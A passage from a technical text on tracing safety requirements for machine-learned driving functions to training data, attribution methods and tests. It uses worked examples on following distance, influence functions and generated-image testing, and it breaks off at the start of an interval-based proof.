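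| Completeness | Do they cover the range of conditions? | Crossing pedestrians are 10 to 100 m away. | Plot of the distances |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | The box around a pedestrian is at most 10% too large in any dimension. | Positions taken from the simulator, and a manual sample |
| Balance | Does each group have a suitable share? | Both sexes and all ages have enough examples. | Comparison with Swedish accident statistics |

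Completeness is the hardest of these. The guidance gives the example of a system that tells 43 road signs apart in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. According to the guidance, most practical systems can't cover everything, so developers must identify the areas they have not covered and explain why the gaps are tolerable.

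SMIRK came close to full coverage by limiting its domain to a simulated country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. Scripts ran eight pedestrian figures through 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in all, and geometric shapes through another 100. The crossing scenarios cover every combination of four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and two directions.

Even so, the dataset has no stationary pedestrians, although one data requirement asks for pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripts use only speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s. In the safety case, the evidence that the data meet this requirement is the varied shapes of the boxes around the pedestrians, which indicate walking and running. Counting pedestrians by speed would have exposed the gap. The trace link is therefore wrong, though the gap may do little harm, since the network processes one image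 at a time and SMIRK braked in all three listed tests with a stationary pedestrian.

Coverage also depends on which images one counts. Children make up 12.5% of the SMIRK dataset, men 50% and women 37.5%. The developers chose these shares to resemble Sweden's fatal accidents, with extra women for fairness. But they trained the network on only three of the eight figures, two men and a woman, and kept the child and the road worker for the final verification. This makes the verification stricter, but the training data then fails the requirement to include all types of pedestrian, even though the dataset as a whole meets it. A trace matrix therefore needs separate counts for training and test data.

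SMIRK's published matrix links 12 requirements on the network to 19 data requirements. The most general network requirement, to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, links to 18 of the 19, so its links barely narrow down which data requirements are relevant. The matrix has no column for a twentieth data requirement, that the data include both positive and negative examples.

It also states that the limit on misses in consecutive images is unrelated to the data requirements. But PER-1 contains such a limit, and that limit does need its own data. Developers should supply long sequences in which a difficulty persists, such as ten seconds of driving into a low sun.

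### Coverage of recorded traffic

In a simulator, the script that creates a scene can also write its tags. On real roads, somebody has to extract the situations from the recordings first. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, do this for nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving. They turn snapshots taken every half second into graphs, whose nodes are lanes, crossings and road users and whose edges record how these are connected. Then they search each graph for nine patterns, including "vehicle driving ahead" and "on roundabout". The set of patterns found defines the type of scene s, and its coverage is

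coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) / n

where c(s) is the number of such scenes in the training data and n is the number considered sufficient. With n = 2,000, a type that occurs 500 times has a coverage of 0.25. A type that occurs 2,000 times and one that occurs 200,000 times both score 1, so the measure finds thin cells but not overfull ones.

The search found a vehicle ahead 19,539 times in 179,144 scenes from Singapore and 24,571 times in 72,480 scenes from Boston. Only 508 scenes in Singapore and 219 in Boston involved a roundabout. In Singapore 5,457 scenes matched no pattern, as did 1,618 in Boston. One of these unmatched scenes appears to show a car park.

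These unmatched scenes are the training-data equivalent of code without a requirement. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), which Braat and colleagues build on, defines one metric for how much of the operational design domain the recordings cover and another for how much of the recordings the list of scenario types covers. A project needs both, because a high score on the first is of little use if the list omits common situations.

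Every measure of coverage depends on a list of what the data should cover. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset contains all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every possible driving situation, and considers the tree-like classifications common in the car industry too simple for the task. A coverage of 95% therefore means that the dataset contains 95% of the situations the engineers listed.

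Coverage has also predicted errors poorly so far. Braat and colleagues trained a planning network on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. They multiplied each scene's coverage by one minus its complexity and expected the network to do better where the product was high. The product's correlation with the network's errors was about −0.1, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. They suggest that a network can get an unfamiliar scene right, and that their nine patterns may omit things that matter. Both explanations are plausible, and either way a coverage score can guide data collection but can't replace a test result.

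*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) starts data collection from the scenarios to capture, checks what existing urban datasets contain and plans new recordings for whatever is missing. It warns that perception software trained on passenger-car recordings may transfer poorly to vehicles whose cameras have a different viewpoint. A truck maker who fills empty cells in the matrix with images from cars would therefore make the matrix more complete but might not improve the network.

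### Tags for following distance

The cell "vehicle driving ahead" is too broad for PER-1 and SYS-1, because it includes both a vehicle 10 m ahead in a traffic jam and one 50 m ahead on an open road. Braat and colleagues also include only road elements within 50 m of the car, so a vehicle 103 m ahead could not be placed in a lane.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) offers a way to choose better tags. It starts with a hazard, lists the events that lead to it, and identifies the conditions that affect each event. For a self-parking car that fails to detect an obstacle, rain, fog and the angle of the sun affect detection, while a wet or sandy surface affects braking. The paper then divides each condition into numerical bands. Its top speed band starts at 60 km/h, which is reasonable in a car park but too wide for a motorway,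 because it would group 60 km/h with 108 km/h even though the minimum gap from DEC-1 grows from 44 m to 103 m between those speeds.

The bands should follow the formula in DEC-1, which depends on both cars' speeds. With the values chosen there, the minimum gap is:

| Own speed | Vehicle ahead equally fast | 10 m/s slower | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 38 m | 51 m | 52 m |
| 20 m/s | 57 m | 75 m | 82 m |
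| 30 m/s | 103 m | 134 m | 159 m |

A gap of 60 m is ample in the first row and far too short in the last. So besides the gap in metres, each example needs tags for the car's own speed, the closing rate (own speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead) and the gap as a fraction of the minimum. Seven speed bands, four closing rates and four fractions make 112 cells. Adding five vehicle types and four kinds of daylight raises this to 2,240.

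Making the table also reveals a mistake in PER-1, which only covers vehicles up to 150 m ahead. At 30 m/s, the minimum distance to a stationary vehicle is 159 m, and PLAN-1 adds a margin of 9 m. PER-1 must therefore cover vehicles up to 168 m ahead, and the dataset must include vehicles at that distance.

The tags must also record two things that no single snapshot shows: whether another driver cut in, because of the exception in SYS-1, and how long the gap has been too short, because of the one-second allowance in SYS-2.

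### When the recorded drivers tailgate

An end-to-end network learns from what drivers did, and drivers often follow too closely. Even those who keep to the two-second rule follow more closely than DEC-1 allows.

Suppose developers tag a recording of such a driver "vehicle ahead, 30 m/s, gap below minimum" and link it to E2E-1, the requirement on the end-to-end network. The link is correct because the requirement applies in the recorded situation, and adding it fills the matrix cell and improves the chart. But the driver keeps a constant speed where SYS-2 requires braking at 4 m/s², so each such recording added to the cell trains the network to break the rule. Dmitriev and colleagues treat training datasets as high-level requirements because data define what a network does, and on that view a recording of tailgating is a wrong requirement.

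A few good examples in the same cell don't solve the problem. Suppose that in 90% of the recordings the driver keeps a constant speed and in 10% the driver brakes at 4 m/s², and that the images give the network no way to tell the two groups apart. With squared error as the loss, training pushes the network's output a towards the value that minimises

0.9 · a² + 0.1 · (a + 4)²

which is a = −0.4 m/s². The network would brake a tenth as hard as SYS-2 requires.

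The matrix therefore needs two entries for each example, one showing whether the example meets the requirement's precondition and one showing whether the recorded action meets the postcondition. Only examples that meet both should count as support for E2E-1. Whoever builds the matrix must decide how to treat examples that meet only the precondition, and each option has a drawback.

- **Remove them.** The network then sees few short gaps and has little to learn from about what to do when another driver cuts in.
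- **Correct the label.** Developers replace the driver's acceleration with the one SYS-2 demands. This works for a single image, but the next image in the recording still shows the road as it looked because the driver did not brake.
- **Generate new examples.** A program that obeys SYS-2 drives in a simulator, and the network imitates it. Developers must then show that the simulated images are relevant to real roads. If a second network supplies the actions, as in openpilot 0.11, that network's behaviour needs checking too.

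Generated examples combined with recordings of drivers who kept their distance are probably the best choice for short gaps. This does not apply to a perception network, because PER-1 is about the measured gap. Recordings of tailgaters are as good as any others there, and they usefully fill cells that careful drivers leave empty.

The same distinction applies to the car that collects the data. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, developers use an experimental vehicle that handles differently from the product, and they record the assumption that this doesn't affect predictions of the distance to the vehicle ahead. That assumption is reasonable for PER-1 but not for an end-to-end network, because DEC-1 depends on how hard the car can brake.

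### Wrong labels and wrong tags

Wrong labels affect what the network learns, unlike wrong tags, which mislead the people who read the matrix. The AMLAS guidance cites a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote. In the earlier airport-sign study, Dmitriev and colleagues found that imprecise boxes around the signs were among the most common causes of failed tests, although software had drawn the boxes.

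Measured labels can be wrong too. Suppose the labels for PER-1 come from a lidar whose reading is 0.1 seconds older than the image. When the car approaches a standing vehicle at 30 m/s, the label overstates the gap by 3 m. That is more than half of the 5 m error that PER-1 allows, and overstating the gap is the dangerous direction. The error disappears when both cars drive equally fast, so a check on steady traffic won't find it.

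Wrong tags do the most harm in rare cells. If 50 of 10,000 images show fog, and an automatic tagger finds all 50 but also wrongly tags 1% of the others, the fog cell will hold about 150 images, two thirds of them without fog. A random sample from the whole dataset would probably miss this, so reviewers should sample each rare cell.

Links between documents go wrong in the same way. SMIRK's test plan links the group of partly hidden pedestrians to the data requirement on viewing angles instead of the one on occlusion, which is two numbers further down.

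### Supplied but not learned

Partly hidden pedestrians also show that a correct link between a requirement and the training data would prove little. SMIRK's data requirement for them specifies "different levels of occlusion" but not how many images. The network found 78% of the pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image in the developers' own test data and 84% in the verification data, compared with 99.9% and 97.9% of all pedestrians. The partly hidden pedestrians made up about one test image in 200. If their share of the training images was similar, the training data included examples of them, but relatively few.

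Children, by contrast, were absent from the training data, yet the complete recognition component, including a filter for unfamiliar input, found 99.4% of them within 80 m, the distance that SMIRK's requirements cover. So whether a cell is filled doesn't establish whether a network has learned the case. The AMLAS guidance requires only data that make it *possible* to develop a model that meets its safety requirements.

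The SAFECOMP reviewer's objection to Aravantinos and Diehl therefore holds as a point about proof. But the reviewer overlooks that developers can also use the tags on test data. SMIRK's testers found that it missed 169 of 778 hidden pedestrians only because they had singled out those images. They would not have noticed these misses in the overall recall of 99.9%.

Tags on both sides also make failures easier to repair. When the airport-sign network did worse on test data than during development, Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the failures and often found too few training images for a particular condition. They added images until the network reached the required precision. For PER-1, an engineer who finds overlong gap estimates behind motorcycles at dusk could look up that cell in the training matrix. If it holds only four images, adding more is the obvious remedy, but if it holds 4,000,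 the engineer must look elsewhere, perhaps at the labels. The matrix doesn't show which images influenced the estimate.

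## Finding which training examples shaped a decision

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, which provides the link that a matrix of tags lacks. If a network brakes too gently behind a van, for example, engineers can use attribution to estimate which recordings contributed most to that decision. They can read both the acceleration command and the video, unlike the single weights in the links to data that Aravantinos and Diehl rejected.

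*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines a training example's contribution to a decision as how the model's output would have changed if that example had been missing from the training data. The direct way to measure this is leave-one-out retraining, in which developers delete the example, train the model again and compare the outputs. Testing each of 100,000 recordings this way takes 100,000 training runs, so nearly all methods estimate the change instead.

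### The influence function

Koh and Liang's estimate comes from robust statistics. Each of N examples has an importance of 1/N in the average loss. The influence function measures how fast the trained weights move when the importance of one example changes a little. The estimate then assumes that they keep moving at this rate until the importance is zero. For any number Q computed from the network, such as the acceleration it commands in one scene:

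change in Q without example i ≈ (1/N) · ∇Q(w)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(w)

- w stands for the trained weights.
- ∇ℓᵢ(w) is the gradient of the loss on example i, that is, the direction in which a change of the weights raises that loss fastest. It is large for examples that the network fits badly.
- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how firmly all the examples together hold the weights in place, and H⁻¹ converts the missing push of example i into a movement of the weights.
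- ∇Q(w) describes how Q responds to small changes in the weights.

Koh and Liang mostly use the loss on a test example as Q. Their derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is not true of neural networks. The Hessian of a network with 100 million weights has 10¹⁶ entries, so methods for large networks approximate H⁻¹.

### A line through three points

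A model with a single weight is enough to check how good the estimate is. Fitting y = θx to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) by squared error gives θ = 23/14 = 1.643. Without the third point, θ is 1.0, a change of −0.643.

The formula needs three numbers. Q is θ itself, so ∇Q = 1. The gradient of the loss on the third point is 2 · 3 · (4.93 − 6) = −6.43, and H is (2/3) · (1 + 4 + 9) = 9.33. The estimate is therefore (1/3) · (−6.43)/9.33 = −0.230, about a third of the true change. For the other points it does better:

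| Point left out | New θ | Actual change | Estimated change | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.692 | +0.049 | +0.046 | 93% |
| (2,2) | 1.900 | +0.257 | +0.184 | 71% |
| (3,6) | 1.000 | −0.643 | −0.230 | 36% |

The estimate falls short because H still includes the removed point. The third point contributes 9 of the 14 units in H, and without it the other two constrain θ much less. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of H. Here h is 9/14, so the correction multiplies −0.230 by 2.8 and gives exactly −0.643.

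Examples with few others like them, such as the handful of recordings of a lorry standing on a motorway at night, have a high h. These examples matter most for safety, and the uncorrected formula underestimates their influence most. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both versions of the formula on five classification tasks, including telling cars from trucks, by leaving out between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The uncorrected estimates were typically too small, while the corrected ones were close to the real changes. The same happened when they planted a car labelled "truck" in the training data, the kind of mistake an engineer would be looking for. But they retrained only a simple classifier on top of an already trained image network, so the tests don't show that the correction works for the network underneath.

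### Twenty frames of one van

Video adds a problem that the correction for single examples doesn't solve. Suppose a camera records the third point for one second at 20 frames a second, so that (3,6) occurs 20 times in the data. Then θ is 1.973. Leaving out one frame changes θ by only −0.0014, because 19 copies remain. Leaving out all 20 frames changes it by −0.973. Adding up the leave-one-out results for the 20 frames, even if each is exact, gives −0.028, which is about 3% of the recording's effect on θ.

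Most attribution methods add up the scores of individual examples. The open-source attribution library *Bergson* (2026) lists this additivity among its assumptions. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) objects that the assumption may hold for random removals but fail when someone removes many closely related examples. A function in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) provides an extreme case. Its output needs at least one of data groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Leaving out any single group changes nothing, so every group gets a leave-one-out score of zero, even though removing both groups 1 and 2 eliminates the output.

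For driving data, the remedy is to score whole recordings instead of frames. *GUILD* (2026) does this for robots, giving each demonstrated movement one score. In the small example, the correction factor for the whole second is 37, and it again gives the exact change. Someone would still have to group ten recordings of the same commute by hand.

### Following or repeating the training

Influence functions in their original form use only the finished weights. Gradient tracing follows the training run instead. TracIn, a method from 2020, takes a number of saved training states wₜ and adds up

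Σ ηₜ · ∇ℓ_query(wₜ) · ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate. A term is positive if a training step on example i also lowers the loss on the query, the output under investigation. A relative called SGD-influence also accounts for how later steps amplify or undo the effect of an earlier one.

To build a datamodel, developers train many networks, each with a random part of the data missing, and fit a linear formula that predicts a network's output on the query from the list of examples it was trained on. TRAK approximates such a formula from compressed gradients of a few trained networks, which takes far less computation. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) counts Shapley values as a separate family of methods. These average an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the data, and an exact calculation for N examples would take 2ᴺ training runs.

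*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by differentiating the query backwards through every training step. This avoids approximating H⁻¹ but still assumes a constant rate. In the three-point example, −0.230 is already the exact influence, yet it is far from −0.643.

### Scoring estimates against retraining

The usual measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Testers remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain the model, and record how its output on the query changes. They repeat this with many random subsets and compute the rank correlation between the actual changes and the changes the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

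The score depends only on order, so it can hide errors in the size of the estimates. The estimates in the table above rank the three points correctly, so they would get a rank correlation of 1, although one is too small by a factor of 2.8. Random subsets also rarely contain all the recordings of one rare situation. A high score is therefore good evidence about ordinary data but weaker evidence about the cases that an accident investigation would depend on.

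Early results in deep networks were mixed. Koh and Liang found that influence estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple digit classifier. For a small convolutional network, they checked the 100 most influential examples, but they continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch, which makes agreement easier. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warned that estimates could be inaccurate when a group of examples is removed. By 2021, Basu, Phillip Pope and Feizi had published *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, which Ilyas and Engstrom cite among the evidence that the best methods before theirs correlated only moderately with retraining.

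Exact differentiation has changed this. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of MAGIC with ten image networks trained from different random seeds and 300 retrained models for each removal rate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined gradient tracing on a narrower task, predicting the effect of dropping one example from one training step.

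| Method | Network | Left out | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Small image network | 1% | 0.25 |
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Small image network | 1% | 0.96 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | Small image network | 1% / 5% | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | Language model, fine-tuning only | 1% / 5% | 0.995 / 0.996 |
| SGD-influence (Deng and colleagues) | Four networks | One example, one step | 0.02 to 0.72 |
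| The same, matched to the optimizer (Deng and colleagues) | Four networks | One example, one step | 0.09 to 0.84 |

The wide ranges in the last two rows come from the learning configuration. The networks were trained with AdamW, a common procedure that adapts the step size for each weight, whereas SGD-influence assumes steps without this adaptation. Even after Deng and colleagues corrected the mismatch, the correlation for one network was 0.09 at a high learning rate and 0.79 at a rate a hundred times lower. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to a method's accuracy on a carmaker's own network, and the carmaker has to measure it again.

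### What it costs

For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. Each query on the small image network took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For 500 failed scenes, MAGIC would take 1,500 to 2,500 times as much computation as training. Chen and colleagues tried to recover the scores for 500 queries from 50 backward passes, but the correlation dropped from 0.91 to 0.34.

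Chen and colleagues point out that one pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, so the engineer could save compute by attributing the average acceleration command over all 500 scenes. But the engineer would not learn whether some recordings worsen the commands in motorway scenes and others those in scenes at dusk.

Checking the method takes more computing time than using it. If a driving network takes a week to train, retraining it 300 times on the same hardware takes almost six years. A company would probably check the method on a smaller network and argue that the result also holds for the larger one.

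MAGIC also requires that small changes to the training data have smooth effects, which is not true of many standard training procedures. One workaround is to treat the network after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps get no score. Gunn's method is not limited to a constant rate and can make the error as small as desired if the outputs are stable under small changes to the data. Halving the error takes about four times the computation and storage. So far Gunn has tested the stability condition only on a tiny language model.

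### Attribution for driving and control

The most direct application to driving is *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which scored 208,413 simulated driving demonstrations for each of three end-to-end planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the next four seconds. To check the scores for one planner, the researchers sorted the demonstrations by score into five equal groups, removed one group at a time and retrained. With all the data, the planner scored 84.3 on a benchmark that combines collisions, lane keeping, progress and similar measures. Removing the two lowest-valued groups, one at a time, raised this result by 0.7 and 1.4 points, while removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.3. The rank correlation between a group's value and the benchmark result after its removal was −0.90, meaning one neighbouring pair of groups was out of order.

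This is evidence that attribution can work on a driving network. But each group contained about 42,000 demonstrations, and values that are right on average over a group that large may be wrong for the ten examples an engineer looks at. The scoring rule also suits data selection better than accident analysis, because it weights each calibration scene by how well the planner did there relative to the average. A demonstration therefore loses value if it would bring the planner closer to the reference path in a scene the planner handled badly.

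The scores hardly carry over between planners, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.11. The top-scoring quarters of the examples for any two planners overlapped by about 0.15 (shared examples divided by all examples in either quarter), compared with 0.14 expected by chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that a demonstration's value depends on the planner that learns from it. Noise in the estimates would also produce low correlations, so part of the difference between planners may not be real. Either way, a traceability link found for one network can't be reused for its successor.

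Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, come closer to the question a safety engineer would ask. They replace Q with a measure of how badly a controller violates a safety limit. For SYS-1 the limit would be d_min − gap ≤ 0, and Q would be

Σₜ (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β · (d_min − gapₜ)))

summed over the moments t of a drive. Each term is close to zero while the gap is ample and close to the shortfall in metres when the gap is much too short. The constant β sets how sharp the transition is. To differentiate Q, the engineer also needs a model of how the car's motion responds to a command.

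Li and colleagues planted faulty demonstrations in the training data of six small controllers for systems including a pendulum, a heating system and a chemical reactor. Combining this measure with two others found the faulty demonstrations better than the standard influence function in 18 of 24 settings and worse in four. When 20 of 100 demonstrations were faulty, the 30 with the highest scores included between 12 and 20 of the faulty ones, compared with six expected by chance. The controllers had no cameras and only two layers of 64 units. Each setting was run only three times, and some results varied greatly.

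### Resemblance, influence and justification

An attribution tool usually presents its result as a row of training images beside the test image, and it is tempting to read too much into the row. Suppose the end-to-end network follows a white van at dusk and commands too little braking. Three invented recordings might compare with that scene as follows:

| Recording | Resembles the scene | Influenced the command | Shows what SYS-2 requires |
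|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating behind a white van at dusk | Yes | Strongly | No |
| Proper braking behind a white van at dusk, one of 5,000 such recordings | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Pulling away from traffic lights at noon | No | Strongly | SYS-2 doesn't apply, since the gap was long enough |

A search for similar images compares only the images and ignores how the model was trained. Koh and Liang show that it is a poor guide to which training images influenced a decision. In their digit classifier, some training images of a 7 made the model *less* likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two as very different.

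An influence estimate is a prediction about what retraining would do, and only retraining can confirm it. *Bergson* offers a substitute test for models too large to retrain. It measures how well attribution retrieves texts that logically imply a given fact. This helps find sources, but a text can imply a fact without having taught it to the model.

An example justifies an output only if it shows the same situation and the action the requirement specifies for it, and the output matches that action. A command that breaks SYS-2 therefore has causes in the training data but no justification. A correct command can also lack justification, for instance if the car kept its distance mainly because of recordings in which drivers hung back to look for an exit.

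### After a test in which the car closed up

Suppose that in this test both vehicles drive at 30 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 80 m, where DEC-1 requires 103 m. SYS-2 demands braking at 4 m/s², and the network commands 0.4. An engineer could proceed like this:

1. Choose the query. The average commanded acceleration over the frames in which SYS-2 required braking is better than the final gap, which also depends on everything the car did before. For a perception network the query would be the error in the estimated gap, as in PER-1.
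2. Retrain on the same data with several other random seeds. If only some of the networks brake too gently, part of the cause lies in the randomness of training, which Ilyas and Engstrom describe as impossible to attribute to data.
3. Score whole recordings, and look at those that pushed hardest towards braking as well as those that pushed against it.
4. Compare the highest-scoring recordings with their tags. If most of them show a short gap and a driver who doesn't brake, tailgating is a plausible cause.
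5. Write down the predicted effect of removing these recordings, then remove them and retrain with the original seed. As a control, do the same with equally many random recordings from the same cell of the matrix.

With invented numbers, a useful result would look like this:

| Training data | Predicted command | Command after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | – | −0.4 m/s² |
| Without the 300 highest-scoring recordings | −1.5 m/s² | −2.3 m/s² |
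| Without 300 random recordings from the same cell | −0.4 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |

The prediction was too small, as first-order estimates often are, but it was made in advance, and the control shows that not just any 300 recordings would have had the same effect. Three hundred recordings are also few enough for people to watch. The command still falls well short of −4 m/s², so the engineer has found only part of the cause.

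If removing the top 300 examples has no more effect than the control, the list is worthless, however convincing its pictures look. Every training example gets a score, so there is always a top 300, even when the network failed because nobody had recorded a suitable example. Attribution can't identify a missing recording, so in that case the engineer has to go back to the coverage matrix.

Removing training examples also may not be a safe repair, even when they are confirmed as the cause of a fault. When Xu and colleagues removed either of their two harmful groups, the average score rose, but the network did worse on at least 2,508 individual scenes. The engineer therefore has to repeat all the distance tests on the retrained network, including those the old network passed.

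## Checking the trained weights by test and by proof

The distance tests that the engineer repeats after retraining provide a separate trace link, from the requirement to the trained weights as a whole. The evidence for this link is that a network with exactly these weights behaves as required, so nobody needs to know which recordings shaped the behaviour. Engineers can gather this evidence by running the network on many examples, or by proving mathematically that no input of a certain kind leads to a forbidden output.

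### The ten-metre rule

Testing `min_gap` requires only a speed and a time gap, but testing a network that drives by camera requires images of situations where the requirement applies. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates these images from the wording of the requirement.

The precondition of Mozumder and colleagues' following-distance rule is that a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The postcondition is that the network must not accelerate. The rule comes from a section of Virginia's driving code that forbids following too closely, which the state's driver's manual expresses as a gap of two, three or four seconds. They deliberately made their rule weaker than the law, so that every failure should also be a breach of the law. They chose 10 metres because it is shorter than any distance the law requires, and they forbid acceleration without requiring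 braking.

They go from the rule to a test result in four steps:

1. Software tags 10,885 images from the driving simulator CARLA. It turns each image into a scene graph, much like those of Braat and colleagues, with relations such as "in" or "within 4 to 7 metres" as edges. By following the edges from the car that carries the camera, a program derives phrases such as "in the same lane".
2. A filter selects the images whose tags satisfy the precondition.
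3. A ready-made image generator, Flux, learns from the selected images, which takes about 80 minutes on one graphics processor. Without this extra training, Flux draws cars coming the wrong way and moves the camera about.
4. The generator draws 1,000 new images. The network under test processes each one, and a one-line check compares its output with the postcondition.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a network that computes a steering angle and an acceleration from a camera image. They repeated the fourth step ten times for each of seven driving rules.

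| Situation in the image | Required output | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle within 10 m, in front, in the same lane | No acceleration | Under 90% |
| Red or yellow light for the car's lane | Deceleration | Under 90% |
| Green light, no vehicle within 10 m in front in the same lane | Acceleration | About 89% |
| Four steering situations, such as a vehicle within 7 m in the lane to the left | No steering to that side | 100% for two rules, 99.7% for the other two |

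Some failures revealed a problem in the requirement. When the network failed to slow down for a red light, the light was often far away. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the requirement.

### False alarms and false passes

A failed test is a false positive if the image doesn't meet the rule's precondition. To estimate how often this happened, several of the researchers independently examined 30 failed images for each rule with a pass rate under 90%. Most of the images met the precondition, but none of the 30 for the green-light rule did. All of them had a vehicle less than 10 m ahead, so the network was right not to accelerate.

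The published false positive rate for this rule is 11.3%, calculated by dividing the false alarms by all tests instead of by the failed ones. The failure rate was also 11.3%, so as far as the sample shows, every failure was a false alarm.

Mozumder and colleagues traced the fault to the data filter. The generator had learned the green-light rule from images that included some with a vehicle 16 to 25 m ahead, which the rule allows. It apparently learned that a vehicle may be ahead but not how far away it must be. After they removed those images and retrained the generator, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and its image didn't match the precondition either. The false positive rate fell to 0.1%.

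The repair also made the tests easier. The rule still requires the car to accelerate when a vehicle is 20 m ahead, but the generator no longer has any examples of this case. A network that keeps the car still whenever it detects a vehicle in its lane could pass the new tests. The trace link should therefore state the narrower precondition that the tests cover.

Nobody examined the images behind the passed tests. Automatic classifiers found that 82.3% of the generated driving images matched their precondition on average, but only 65% did for the worst rule. The classifiers also make mistakes, and accepted only 94.8% of real images whose tags matched. After correction for these mistakes, roughly one generated image in eight shows the wrong situation, and passing a test on such an image is no evidence that the network meets the requirement.

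### When a failure is lawful

The ten-metre rule has a flaw at low speed. A car at 5 m/s covers 10 m in two seconds, so below that speed the two-second distance is shorter than 10 m. A driver travelling at 3 m/s, 8 m behind the next car, has a gap of 2.7 seconds and may lawfully speed up a little, but a network that does the same fails the test. The generated images have no speed attached, so testers can't separate these failures from those where speeding up would be unlawful. Adding "at 5 m/s or more" to the precondition would fix the rule, but the test would then have to supply a speed with each image.

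The ten-metre rule covers very little of SYS-1 at high speed. At 30 m/s the car must keep a gap of 103 m, but a network that accelerates at a gap of 11 m doesn't break the rule. Generated images are poorly suited to testing these larger distances. PER-1 allows an error of 5 m in the estimated gap, so testers need to know the true gap much more exactly than that, and Mozumder and colleagues point out that even people struggle to tell 9.5 m from 10.5 m in an image. A simulator that records each vehicle's position is a better source of tests for PER-1. Generated images can be used for requirements that depend on rough distances.

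### 300 million hours

The network passed all 10,000 tests for two of the steering rules, but its failure rate may still be above zero. If it failed on a share p of the images the generator draws, it would pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the network fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 images, but only for images of the kind the generator draws.

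The same reasoning applies to hours of driving. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow their lane-centring car fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim the limit with 95% confidence, the testers need this probability to be at most 0.05 when λ is 10⁻⁸:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours

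One car driving day and night would need about 34,000 years for this, and a thousand cars would need 34 years. If one failure occurs, the required time rises to 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes one failure rate for all conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object that this is rarely true of a learned component, whose performance depends strongly on the situation. Suppose it snows during 1% of the test hours. The 3 × 10⁸ hours then include 3 × 10⁶ hours of snow, which by the same formula only support a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour of snow. In a country where it snows during 20% of driving hours, snow alone could cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour of driving, which is 20 times the limit of 10⁻⁸.

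Herd and colleagues instead divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with little wind at night. They count successes and failures separately in each situation and calculate how uncertain each result is. With their usual setting, the uncertainty after n observations is 2/(n + 2), so a situation that nobody has observed has an uncertainty of 1. They then combine the results into an overall figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. This shows an assessor which situations need more hours, though it doesn't reduce the total number needed.

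The observations can come from running the network in ordinary cars without letting it control them, which engineers call shadow mode. Like recorded video, shadow mode suits PER-1 but not E2E-1, because the car never carries out the network's commands.

### A proof by intervals

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without any driving. The property to prove is a partial specification like Salay and Czarnecki's, with the precondition written as a set X of inputs and the postcondition as a set Y of allowed outputs of the network f:

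for every x in X: f(x) is in Y

A small invented network shows how such a proof works. It computes an acceleration a in m/s² from the gap g in metres and the speed v in m/s:

a = 0.3 · ReLU(g − 0.5v) − 0.1 · ReLU(v − g)

ReLU, a function that many networks apply between their layers, leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns 0 for all others. The first neuron speeds the car up when the gap is longer than half a second, and the second slows it down when the gap is shorter than one second.

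The property is that the car never accelerates when the gap is between 5 and 10 m and the speed between 20 and 30 m/s. Testing every combination is impossible, but one can calculate with the whole ranges at once:

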